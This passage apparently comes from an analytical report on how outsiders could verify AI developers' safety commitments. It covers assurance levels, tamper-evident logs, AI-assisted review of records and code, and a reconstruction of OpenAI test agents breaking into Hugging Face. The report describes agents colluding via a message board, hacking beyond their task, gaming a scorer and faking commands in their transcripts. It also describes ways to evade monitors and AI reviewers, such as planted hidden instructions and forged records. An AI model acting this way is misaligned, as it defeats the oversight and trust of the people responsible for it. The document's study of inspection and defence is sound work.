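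OpenAI's published replies address other matters. It says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord of September 2026, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. OpenAI also says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. A later phase could therefore cover its commitments, but OpenAI hasn't promised this.

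Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also complains there that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance, but it doesn't explain the lack of Slack access. That access matters a great deal for checking whether a developer carried out a procedure, because if a manager asks a tester to finish early to meet a launch date, the request is far more likely to be in a message than in the test report.

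Employees also need to feel safe talking to assessors. OpenAI recently fired three people who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak calls the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to drop. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the firings involved inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they may discourage colleagues from speaking freely.

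The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) used public information to assess whether OpenAI has complied with the commitments it made to state attorneys general when it restructured. The group lists decisions that an inspector would want to trace after an incident, such as how to test an unreleased model, whether to supervise it, and how soon to resume training. Public information can show that such decisions went badly, but rarely whether the people who made them followed the required steps.

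Anthropic names verifying its safety commitments as one purpose of embedded evaluation. Its choice of Accenture raises doubts about the evaluator's independence, because the two companies already do business together. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that they formed a group of 30,000 people to be trained on Claude, and that Accenture expected its work with partners such as Anthropic to more than double in a year. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation directly, although it says pooled or government money should pay for it in the long term. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on the day of the announcement saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no money from AI companies,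 but critics also question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Even a reviewer everybody trusts may not be able to show its evidence. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says METR based this partly on interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data, and that redactions kept it from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. His argument has some force, but a government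 deciding whether to slow its own developers would hardly accept a rival's progress figures from a reviewer whose evidence it couldn't see.

### Levels of assurance

An "audit" can be anything from a week of reading documents to permanent surveillance, so readers need a way to judge how much to trust a favourable verdict. AVERI, which ran the double-blind test of Gemini, proposed a scale in January 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI's framework had 47 co-authors and defined four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is an audit of limited duration, and the highest is continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the developer.

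A six-week pilot on machines that the developer supplies, with staff and records that it approves, presumably belongs near the bottom of that scale. An auditor who assumes good faith can still find honest mistakes and help a company that wants to improve. Rival governments would need the top level, because they would have to assume that the other side's developers might lie.

The arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI are also voluntary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public. An agreement would have to make these arrangements mandatory and set a minimum level for each kind of claim.

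### Access logs and penetration tests

Rules on security divide into the same three claims. Suppose an agreement says that only 20 named employees may copy a model's weights. The access list shows that the rule exists, and the access log helps show whether the developer followed it. Each time an account opens the weights file, the log can record the account, the time, the machine and the amount of data read. Ordinary software can compare every entry with the list and flag an approved account that reads the whole file, perhaps 1.5 terabytes, at an hour when its owner never works.

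A log records accounts, however, and a thief using an approved employee's password looks just like that employee. An administrator might also delete an embarrassing entry. To prevent silent deletion, the system can chain the entries together. If *H* is a hash function and *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry, it computes

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).

Each hash depends on all the earlier entries, so removing or changing one alters every hash that follows. If the developer sends the inspector the latest hash each evening, the inspector can detect any later change to the entries from previous days. Like any commitment, the chain can't show that the record is true or complete. For example, if someone copied the weights by a route that the log doesn't cover, the log would have no entry for it.

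A penetration test looks for such routes. People or AI agents attack the system with the owner's permission and report how far they got. METR and Redwood's search for ways around OpenAI's monitoring was similar. As with tests of dangerous skills, a successful attack proves much more than a failed one. If a system has five flaws and the testers find each with 60% probability, independently of the others, they have only about an 8% chance of finding all five. The developer will then fix the flaws the testers found and may honestly declare the system secure even though others remain.

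### AI agents that read the company's records

An inspector with access to a company's internal messages would have too many to read by hand. A company with 5,000 employees who each send 40 messages a day produces about 50 million messages in a working year. At 30 tokens each, that is 1.5 billion tokens, which an AI model could read for about $7,500 at $5 per million tokens. Following each conversation in context would cost several times more, but still much less than one investigator's salary. AI agents could look for a skipped test, a changed result, or an instruction to hide something from the inspector.

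The best evidence on how well this works comes from the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who had six days on site and far more material than they could read. They reported that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", as quoted by Mother Jones. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

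That job was unusually hard because the agents had to explain what many other agents had done and why. Checking whether a risk review addresses five required topics is easier, and a model released after August may do it better. But the complaints match what Treutlein and colleagues found when their auditing agent described sabotage correctly in its notes but did not convey it in the summary. The limited evidence supports using agents to find records for people to read, but not yet letting the agents decide whether a developer complied.

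To partly guard against wrong and overconfident findings, an inspector can require the agent to attach the exact passage behind each finding, use ordinary software to confirm that the passage appears in the records, and have a person judge what it means. If the agent wrongly flags one message in 10,000, that person would have about 5,000 false flags to review each year, which would take roughly ten weeks of work at five minutes each.

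Details that an agent misses are harder to deal with, because nobody knows where to look for them. A second agent helps if it makes different mistakes. If each agent independently misses 30% of violations, both will miss only 9%. But if 20% of violations appear in wording that no current model understands as a violation, adding agents can't bring the misses below 20%. The parties could measure how many violations the agents miss by planting invented ones in a copy of the records, as the researchers in the previous section planted behaviours in models. People who know the company should write the invented violations, since employees refer to a skipped test by its nickname or just say that "the usual thing" can wait.

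A company has good reason to refuse such access because its messages also contain trade secrets and private matters. An AI reader under the safeguards that Shumailov and colleagues propose could make the request more acceptable if it reported only passages relevant to the agreed rule. The parties would have to decide who sees each reported passage first. If the developer can object to a passage before the inspector reads it, a neutral referee must also be able to read it.

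### Records written for the auditor

Once employees know that an inspector reads their messages, some will write differently. A cautious manager will discuss a doubtful release by phone. Lawyers will suggest wording for risk reviews, and the reviews will start to resemble one another. Much of this already happens in any company that expects a lawsuit. The records would look more complete than before but reveal less about what people thought.

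A developer that intends to cheat can now use a language model to forge a year of meeting minutes, test reports and replies in an afternoon, including plausible disagreements and spelling mistakes. This used to take many hours of human work. An AI inspector that judges records by whether they sound right would be especially easy to fool if the developer could practise on its own copy of the inspector. The forged files could also contain instructions aimed at the AI reader, such as a sentence in white text telling it to treat the review as complete. The inspector's software should therefore give the records to the model strictly as material to examine, and the parties should test whether planted instructions change the verdict.

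Daily hashes prevent a developer from writing last year's minutes this year, but not from writing false minutes on the day of the meeting. To detect false minutes, the inspector needs records that serve some other purpose and that the safety team doesn't control. A real sabotage test uses chips for a certain number of hours, produces transcripts, and leaves traces in the job scheduler (the program that assigns work to machines). Its result probably also leads somebody to change something. Software can check whether the times and quantities agree, and an AI model can look for a test report that nobody mentions elsewhere. Each extra record that must agree makes forgery harder, particularly if a different team keeps it.

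Staff testimony remains the hardest evidence to fake. In October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to CNA. An interviewer could interview three people separately about who objected at a meeting and what happened next, then compare their accounts with the minutes. The developer can coach three employees more easily than thirty, so the inspector should choose whom to interview from the attendance records instead of a list of approved staff.

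## Reconstructing events from logs: the Hugging Face attack

Interviews help little when software has acted without any employee knowing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI learned of it nine days after the break-in began. Most of what outsiders now know about the agents' behaviour comes from transcripts and from logs, which are records of activity on a computer system.

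The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a string of text, called a flag, as proof. They ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI meant them to work in isolation. From 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks left one another messages in a shared store of software packages. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, and over the next three days the group gained administrator-level control of parts of Hugging Face's systems. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

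### Two companies' records

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble earlier. According to its technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store as a message board. They advised that the run could continue. Another team had noticed similar activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. An inspector who checked only the alert system would have found that it worked, so inspectors should also check what staff decided after each alert.

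A later alert, on 19 July, led OpenAI to an outside storage account where the agents had left Hugging Face credentials. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled. Hugging Face had found the same storage account, and the address of OpenAI's package store, in its own investigation. Such a match is strong evidence because neither company could edit the other's records.

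### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had agreed to seven questions, covering which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed. The agreed period was 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July, which covers almost all the transcripts.

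The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They relied on data that OpenAI supplied at their request, so they had to find out how much was missing. Their answer changed greatly over three visits.

| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI chose them | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | A search for keywords linked to steps in the break-in | Unknown |
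| 5–6 August | The same set, about 285 | The same search | Roughly 30% of messages about the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in all | OpenAI added the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's address | A bit over 90% of activity on the board |

The investigators estimated the coverage by comparing the transcripts with a copy of the message board. On the last visit, they drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the point where each was written. It found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. METR concluded that it had transcripts from the agents that wrote well over 95% of the messages. The sample just about supports this, because if agents missing from the dataset had written 5% of the messages, a sample of 100 would include at most one of theirs only about 4% of the time.

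This is the most convincing completeness check in the cases so far, and it succeeded because the investigators kept asking for more. If they had stopped after the second visit, they would have covered less than a third of the attack, even if they had read everything without error.

However, the check can't reveal conversations held entirely off the board, and the agents also shared files through outside services. METR's scans suggest that these services carried a small minority of the messages. METR also saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI rebuilt the package store and cleared an earlier board, and it relied on OpenAI's statement that no critical steps were missing. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company preserved the old storage, so another investigator might still be able to check that statement.

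### AI agents as readers

The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. Even at three million each, reading 1,300 of them would take one person almost a century of full-time work. OpenAI gave the investigators free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they used roughly $400,000 worth. They could eventually process up to 400 million tokens a minute, enough to read that much text in about ten minutes.

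| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Selecting the final set of transcripts | A text search by OpenAI |
| Sorting messages by type | Fixed text patterns, which AI agents helped write |
| Matching messages to their authors | AI agents |
| Searching for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people | GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript, and people read selected passages |
| Estimating when each action took place | A program written by an AI agent, which the investigators checked against 20 exact times from OpenAI |
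| Finding out how OpenAI had assembled the data | People, who spoke with nine OpenAI researchers |

Some of the AI agents' errors were basic. One agent omitted a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together, the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had to accept much of it without checking.

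GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacker had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and its analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI agent review the case, it said the first may have overstated the concern, since the attacker had approval from the other agents on the message board.

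GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected any. An inspector should avoid relying on a model that is under investigation, or at least have an unrelated model repeat part of the analysis.

### Transcripts that the agents had altered

The agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so many looked for ways to falsify the record. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain a command or a result that the agent faked. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST" instead.

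All the fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They can't rule out better ones, which would be harder to notice. They argue that agents that had learned to erase all traces would probably have left some partly successful attempts along the way, and they found none. This is reasonable, but their searches weren't very sensitive. An early search for deception missed all the faked commands, and a later search designed to find them still missed some, including those of the agent that started the message board.

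The chained hashes described earlier for access logs wouldn't solve this problem, because these entries were false when they were written. An inspector needs a second record of what each command really did, made by a machine the agent can't control.

### What the investigators counted and what they inferred

The count of messages is fairly reliable. The investigators identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files on the board. They couldn't classify about 82,000 other entries, mostly fragments of files, but estimated that these contained a few thousand more messages and a few hundred more files, which gives the published figure of over 70,000. About 1,200 agents took part in the board, which is close to the number of transcripts that mention its address (1,196).

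The figure of about 700 attackers depends more on judgement. It comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the transcripts, which counted supporting activities, such as searching for exposed Hugging Face credentials, as part of the attack. A narrower definition would presumably give a smaller number.

The agents' motive required the most interpretation. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked. Within hours of starting the board, agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task without using the specified flaw. They thought the scorer would disqualify a flag obtained that way, but OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag itself.

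METR's evidence includes an AI agent's classification of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. The classifier labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for around 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. The investigators say the two motives are hard to separate, because an agent might want another's transcript to learn how the scorer had treated it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. METR's explanation seems plausible, but it is an inference from labels that the investigators didn't have time to check in detail.

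OpenAI has firmer evidence about what drew agents to the message board. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This comparison strongly suggests that agents turned to the board when they were stuck, and it doesn't rely on guessing what they were thinking.

Some events remain unexplained even with the transcripts. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all those the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know why.

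### What the exclusion of training left open

The behaviour seems to have started in training, but the agreed scope of the investigation excluded how it arose there. OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May, when one agent requested a missing file from the others during a training run. The investigators couldn't examine whether training had rewarded such messages or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would address the cause. One OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents followed one another's requests because training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases, but testing that explanation was also out of scope.

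METR had earlier proposed a much fuller investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that investigators would examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had strengthened the misbehaviour, and that the work could take weeks or months. After the August reports, Michael Chen, an AI adviser to California's emergency services office, called for outsiders to examine the training findings, according to MINT. The checkpoints that Apollo wants outsiders to see would be the natural place to start.

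OpenAI could also redact the report, as it can with its embedded assessors. METR says some of its judgement calls in drafting took into account the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted a neutral party to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Such a party would suit an international agreement better, since a suspected developer shouldn't choose which questions the inspector may ask.

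### Searching again with hindsight

OpenAI used AI monitors to search its own training records, including the models' written reasoning, actions and final answers. It found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI says training then reinforced the cheating, which may have encouraged similar behaviour in July, but no outsider has confirmed this.

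The company also says it improved the monitor's recall for these behaviours "using the hindsight of our investigation". Recall is the share of real cases that a search catches, or 1 − *m* in the notation used earlier. Improving recall this way is sensible for reconstructing a known incident, but the improvement is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch something new.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is an estimate made afterwards, because the monitors weren't running on these tests. If the current system includes what OpenAI learned from the incident, it should do well on that incident, so a fairer trial would use violations its designers had never seen.

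A rising trend can also mislead if the share of cheating that the monitor catches changes during training. Suppose a model cheats 100 times early in a run and 100 times late in it, but describes its cheating more openly towards the end. If the monitor catches 40 of the early cases and 80 of the late ones, its count will double even though the amount of cheating hasn't changed. To test for this, people could read random samples of transcripts from both stages, including ones the monitor did not flag.

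Later searches are possible only if the developer keeps its old records. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured tests had reached real organisations, at least three months after the earliest of those tests in April. If OpenAI had deleted transcripts after 30 days, a search that began on 20 July would have found nothing from May. An agreement should set a minimum storage period and require the developer to hand over hashes of the transcripts as it stores them.

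### Written reasoning as evidence

The investigators learned things from the agents' written reasoning that a list of actions couldn't have shown. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, and one justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". The investigators could also look for thoughts that led to no action, and found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human but none did.

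The agents also seem to have made little effort to falsify their reasoning. Many aimed to alter the record of their actions, but a search for attempts to fool the scorer through written reasoning found none. METR isn't sure why, but one possibility it raises is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, so they may not have learned to account for a scorer reading it. If a developer began rewarding reasoning that looked innocent, an inspector could no longer assume that agents weren't falsifying it.

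Even candid reasoning was often so abbreviated that METR marked parts of its paraphrases as uncertain. OpenAI also limited the published report to 30 verbatim passages, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so outside readers can't check much of the interpretation.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. If Astra were under investigation, a search like the one in August might miss more, and finding no suspicious reasoning would be weaker evidence that Astra was not responsible. An inspector would have to rely more on actions and on records kept by others. An access log that shows an agent using a stolen password is evidence of a break-in even if no one can read the agent's reasoning. But without the reasoning, it would be much harder to show that the agent knew it was breaking a rule.

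## Whether forbidden research is under way: reviewing code and experiments

Forbidden research is harder to identify than a break-in, which an inspector can prove from an access log because everyone agrees on what a break-in is. Two teams may run almost identical experiments, one to make models safer and the other to make them more capable, and an inspector who reads both sets of code must decide whether either team broke the rules.

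A draft treaty from November 2025 shows what those rules could look like. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, and they concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

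The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some existing models exceeded. But the cap would slowly become less effective, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve in two years what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. They therefore want to stop this research as well, though they admit they aren't happy about it.

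### What the draft forbids

The draft's Article VIII covers four kinds of research:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing it requires
- ways to spread training over many sites so that it escapes monitoring, or to get around the limits on operations
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips
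- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international technical body would classify this research as controlled or prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and open it to review. Nobody could do prohibited research, and governments could not fund, host, teach or publish it. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

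A safety team might train hundreds of small models to study how deception develops and, to save money, invent a training method that needs half the usual operations. The draft's test for training methods is what the research would achieve, so the team's good intentions don't help. It is unclear whether a halving counts as "dramatic", since the draft gives no number. At the historical rate, a halving equals about seven and a half months of progress. The draft's exceptions for safety evaluations appear in the article on training runs and probably would not cover a new method. The team would probably have to report the method as an inadvertent discovery, through a secure channel that each country must provide, and wait for a ruling. At that point, nobody may know whether the saving persists in larger models.

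A second case is a company that has stopped training new models and instead builds a better harness for an old one. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much that can achieve. The harness doesn't alter the weights, and the article restricts improvements to training. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models also excludes prompting and anything else that doesn't change a model's parameters. On this reading, the company may go ahead. But the commentary on the same article calls for the ban to include advances in the algorithms for running a finished model. Two honest inspectors could therefore reach opposite verdicts, and the parties would have to fix the text, because a more capable inspector couldn't resolve the conflict.

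The head of the technical body could also change the boundaries of forbidden research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the coalition's executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. An inspector would therefore have to judge each experiment by the rules in force on the day it ran. Ordinary software can identify which rules applied, but people would have to decide the first borderline cases.

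Those decisions would also be the only way to measure an AI inspector's accuracy. Suppose the parties give the same 200 projects to American experts, Chinese experts and an AI model, and the two groups of experts disagree about 30 of them. No one can say whether the model got those 30 right. A claim that it detects 95% of violations would apply only to the cases on which the experts agree.

### Five ways to look for it

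Scher's June 2026 catalogue of 28 mechanisms uses the draft treaty as its framework. Eight are meant to find or deter covert projects, twelve apply to declared organisations, five apply to declared chips, and three would keep dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. Several of the 28 involve examining the research itself or the resulting models, and the table lists five of these.

| Mechanism | What it needs | What it misses |
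|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted code review | All research and production code, ideally with experiment logs and documents | Code kept elsewhere, or written to mislead the reviewer |
| Registration of research plans | An honest description before work starts | Unregistered projects, and harmless plans with unforeseen results |
| Review of large training runs | The code for every such run on monitored chips | Small runs, and training in secret data centres |
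| Monitoring of what models are asked to do | The prompts, tool use and outputs on monitored chips | Disguised requests, and models running on other chips |
| Tests for unexplained capability gains | Access to each new model, and a forecast of how it should perform | Secret models, and skills that testers fail to bring out |

Software companies already use AI models to look for bugs in new code, and Scher suggests adapting such tools to look for violations. An AI reviewer could report that a piece of code implements a new training algorithm without showing a human inspector how the algorithm works. The reviewer would have to be competent, hard to manipulate and not trying to sabotage the inspection. An outside inspector would also need proof that every required review took place. Monitored chips could be made to start a job only if the reviewer has signed the hash of the job's code. This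 would stop a developer from showing the reviewer one program and running another on those chips, but not on chips outside the system.

Registration resembles the approval that medical researchers need before they experiment on people. Scher expects it mainly to prevent accidental violations and to remove excuses, since a team that registers one plan and carries out another can hardly claim to have misunderstood the rules. It is of limited use against unexpected results, because nobody can reliably predict where research will lead. A code reviewer could also compare the code with the registered plan.

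The draft treaty is strictest about large training runs. Anyone planning a run of more than 10²² operations would have to hand over all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the code could use only techniques on an approved list. The list makes the inspector's job much easier. An AI model might well be able to detect that a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training) isn't on the list, whereas predicting whether the optimiser could speed up progress towards superintelligence takes rare expertise. Scher considers this kind of review especially valuable because a covert team with few chips of its own would want to use the large monitored clusters to train models using its discoveries.

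Monitoring requests to AI models is difficult because forbidden research consists mostly of ordinary tasks. A programmer at a hospital and a member of a covert team might both ask a model why their training became unstable after 2,000 steps. AI companies already run classifiers that look for prohibited uses, and Scher thinks they could add AI research fairly easily. Proving to outsiders that the classifiers check every request would be much harder, since a capable model can run on relatively few chips.

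The last mechanism uses a model's performance to look for signs of forbidden research. If developers use only approved techniques, a new model should perform about as well as earlier models trained with the same amount of computing. Suppose a developer declares a run of 3 × 10²³ operations, and the model performs like earlier models that took 9 × 10²³. The developer may have found a method worth about a year of progress at the historical rate. But the inspector would have to predict performance accurately enough to detect a threefold difference, and Scher notes that researchers still lack a firm basis for such forecasts. He would treat a surprising gain only as a reason to investigate. A normal score would prove even less, because a test can miss skills that a model has.

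### Can a model tell when code departs from its description?

An AI reviewer given a registered plan and the code would have to check whether the code does what the plan says and nothing else. Researchers have measured a very similar skill on scientific papers, whose published code often differs from the method described in the text.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, collected 92 real discrepancies between 72 papers, mostly on AI, and their code. They drew these from complaints on the code-sharing site GitHub and from reports by people who had tried to reproduce the work. In one case, the code squeezed two values into the range from 0 to 1, a step missing from the paper's formula. They also had GPT-5 create 543 artificial discrepancies by altering code from various sciences. They then gave 22 models each paper with its code and asked for a list of discrepancies. Another AI model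 compared these lists with the known discrepancies.

The best two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of the real discrepancies. Models did best when the paper described a step that was absent from the code, and worst when the code contained something important that the paper never mentioned. The second kind is harder to find because the model has no description to search for, and the undescribed step sits among thousands of lines of routine engineering that no paper would mention. This is a problem for an inspector, because a developer hiding forbidden research would register a harmless plan and leave the forbidden part out of it.

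The models also performed worse on longer material, and most of the leading ones did worst on the newest papers, which were less likely to be in their training data. An inspector would be reading large amounts of code that no model had been trained on.

False reports were less common. For 20 papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the reports that didn't match any known discrepancy. They judged 94% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro correct, compared with 86% from GPT-5 and 67% from the small open model GPT-OSS 20B. They point out that a person can check and discard a false report, whereas a missed discrepancy gives false reassurance.

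Later work on the same 92 cases did considerably better. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, divided the job among several AI agents. Some start from the paper and search the code for each step, as a single model tends to do. Others start from the code and check whether the paper mentions what they find. The percentages that Liu and colleagues report for GPT-5.4 correspond to these counts:

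| Set-up | Discrepancies found, out of 92 | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 54 (59%) | 5 |
| Several agents searching in both directions | 69 (75%) | 24 |
| The same, with negotiation and filtering (Dude) | 74 (80%) | 5 |

Searching in both directions found more discrepancies but also produced many false reports, for two reasons. First, a paper may describe a step so loosely that several versions of the code would fit, and an agent that assumes one version will report the others as discrepancies. In Dude, the agents discuss such cases for up to two rounds, and the one reading the paper makes the description more precise. Second, code contains many details that don't belong in a paper, so Dude filters out those that have little to do with the paper's contribution. Across four models, Dude's gain over a single agent was largest for code that the paper left out, where it averaged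 28.5 percentage points. With GPT-5.4, Dude used only about 7% more text than the single agent.

Even so, four-fifths is probably too optimistic for an inspection. The discrepancies often have innocent causes, such as a simplified description or a later update to the code, and the experiments didn't test deliberate concealment. A cheat could also test ways of hiding code on its own copy of Dude. The filter would be an obvious target, since it is designed to ignore code that looks unimportant.

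Liu and colleagues also ran Dude on 20 recent papers from leading AI conferences and confirmed 45 real discrepancies, an average of more than two per paper. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a similar test for bioinformatics in *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* and describe inconsistencies in real software from that field. If honest researchers depart from their own descriptions this often, a mismatch between plan and code is weak evidence of a violation. The inspector would still have to work out whether the undescribed part was forbidden or someone had just forgotten to describe it.

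### Instructions hidden for the reviewer

Researchers have already tried to manipulate AI reviewers. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported that it had found papers, posted online before peer review, with hidden instructions for AI models to give only positive reviews. Authors had made the text white or extremely small so that people wouldn't notice it. One author defended the practice as a way to counter lazy reviewers who leave the reading to AI.

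A developer hiding forbidden research would have far more at stake than these authors, who wanted a good review. It could write in a code comment that the inspectors had already approved a function, or give a new optimiser the name of one on the approved list. A filter that looks for instructions would miss the false name, and misleading names fool people too.

Ordinary software can remove some of the danger before the AI model reads anything. It can turn a document into an image and pass on only what a person would see. It can also delete the comments from code and replace the names with neutral ones. The inspector could then review both the original code and the altered version, and if its verdicts differed, the code would deserve a closer look.

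This protection also makes code harder to review, because honest comments help the reviewer understand it. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych withheld the papers and supplied only the code, the leading models still found about half as many real discrepancies as they had with both. The models probably relied partly on the explanations and summaries that programmers leave with their code, and partly on what they remembered of the papers.

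### Ten violations in a million code changes

Even a reviewer that nobody can fool would raise a great many false alarms. Suppose the developers under an agreement make one million code changes in a year, of which ten belong to forbidden research. An AI reviewer detects 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted changes. It will raise

0.95 × 10 = 9.5 correct flags and 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 false ones.

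Only about one flag in 1,050 points to an actual violation. This is consistent with the low number of false reports in the experiments with papers, because every paper in the main test contained at least one known discrepancy, whereas here only one change in 100,000 is a violation.

People could check all 10,000 of these flags each year. At half an hour each, that would take 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Rival governments would worry more about the access, because each check would show a foreign inspector a piece of a developer's secret code, nearly always without revealing any forbidden research. The inspectors would also get used to dismissing flags, and might then miss one of the rare real ones.

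A second AI review could reduce the number of flags before a person sees any code. If it keeps 90% of the correct flags, 8.55 of the 9.5 remain on average, and the two stages together catch about 86% of violations. How useful the remaining flags are depends on how many false ones the second stage lets through.

| Share of false flags that pass the second stage | False flags left | Share of remaining flags that are real |
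|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 46% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 90% |

For about half of the remaining flags to be real, the second stage must clear 99.9% of the permitted changes that the first stage wrongly flagged. This is hard because these are the permitted changes that look most like forbidden research. A second copy of the same model would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes, so the second stage needs different evidence, such as the registered plan, the experiment's results or the amount of computing the job used.

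Judging whole projects would help even more, since a line of research normally involves many changes. If the million changes belong to 5,000 projects, ten of them forbidden, the same error rates would give about 50 false flags and 9.5 correct ones. A second stage that cleared 90% of the false flags and kept 90% of the correct ones would leave about five false flags and eight or nine correct ones, few enough for people to investigate each thoroughly.

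But the same error rates may not hold for a whole project, because models miss more when they have more to read. A developer could also spread the forbidden work across several permitted projects so that none looked suspicious. The inspector would then have to track people and results from one project to another.

### Research that fits on eight chips

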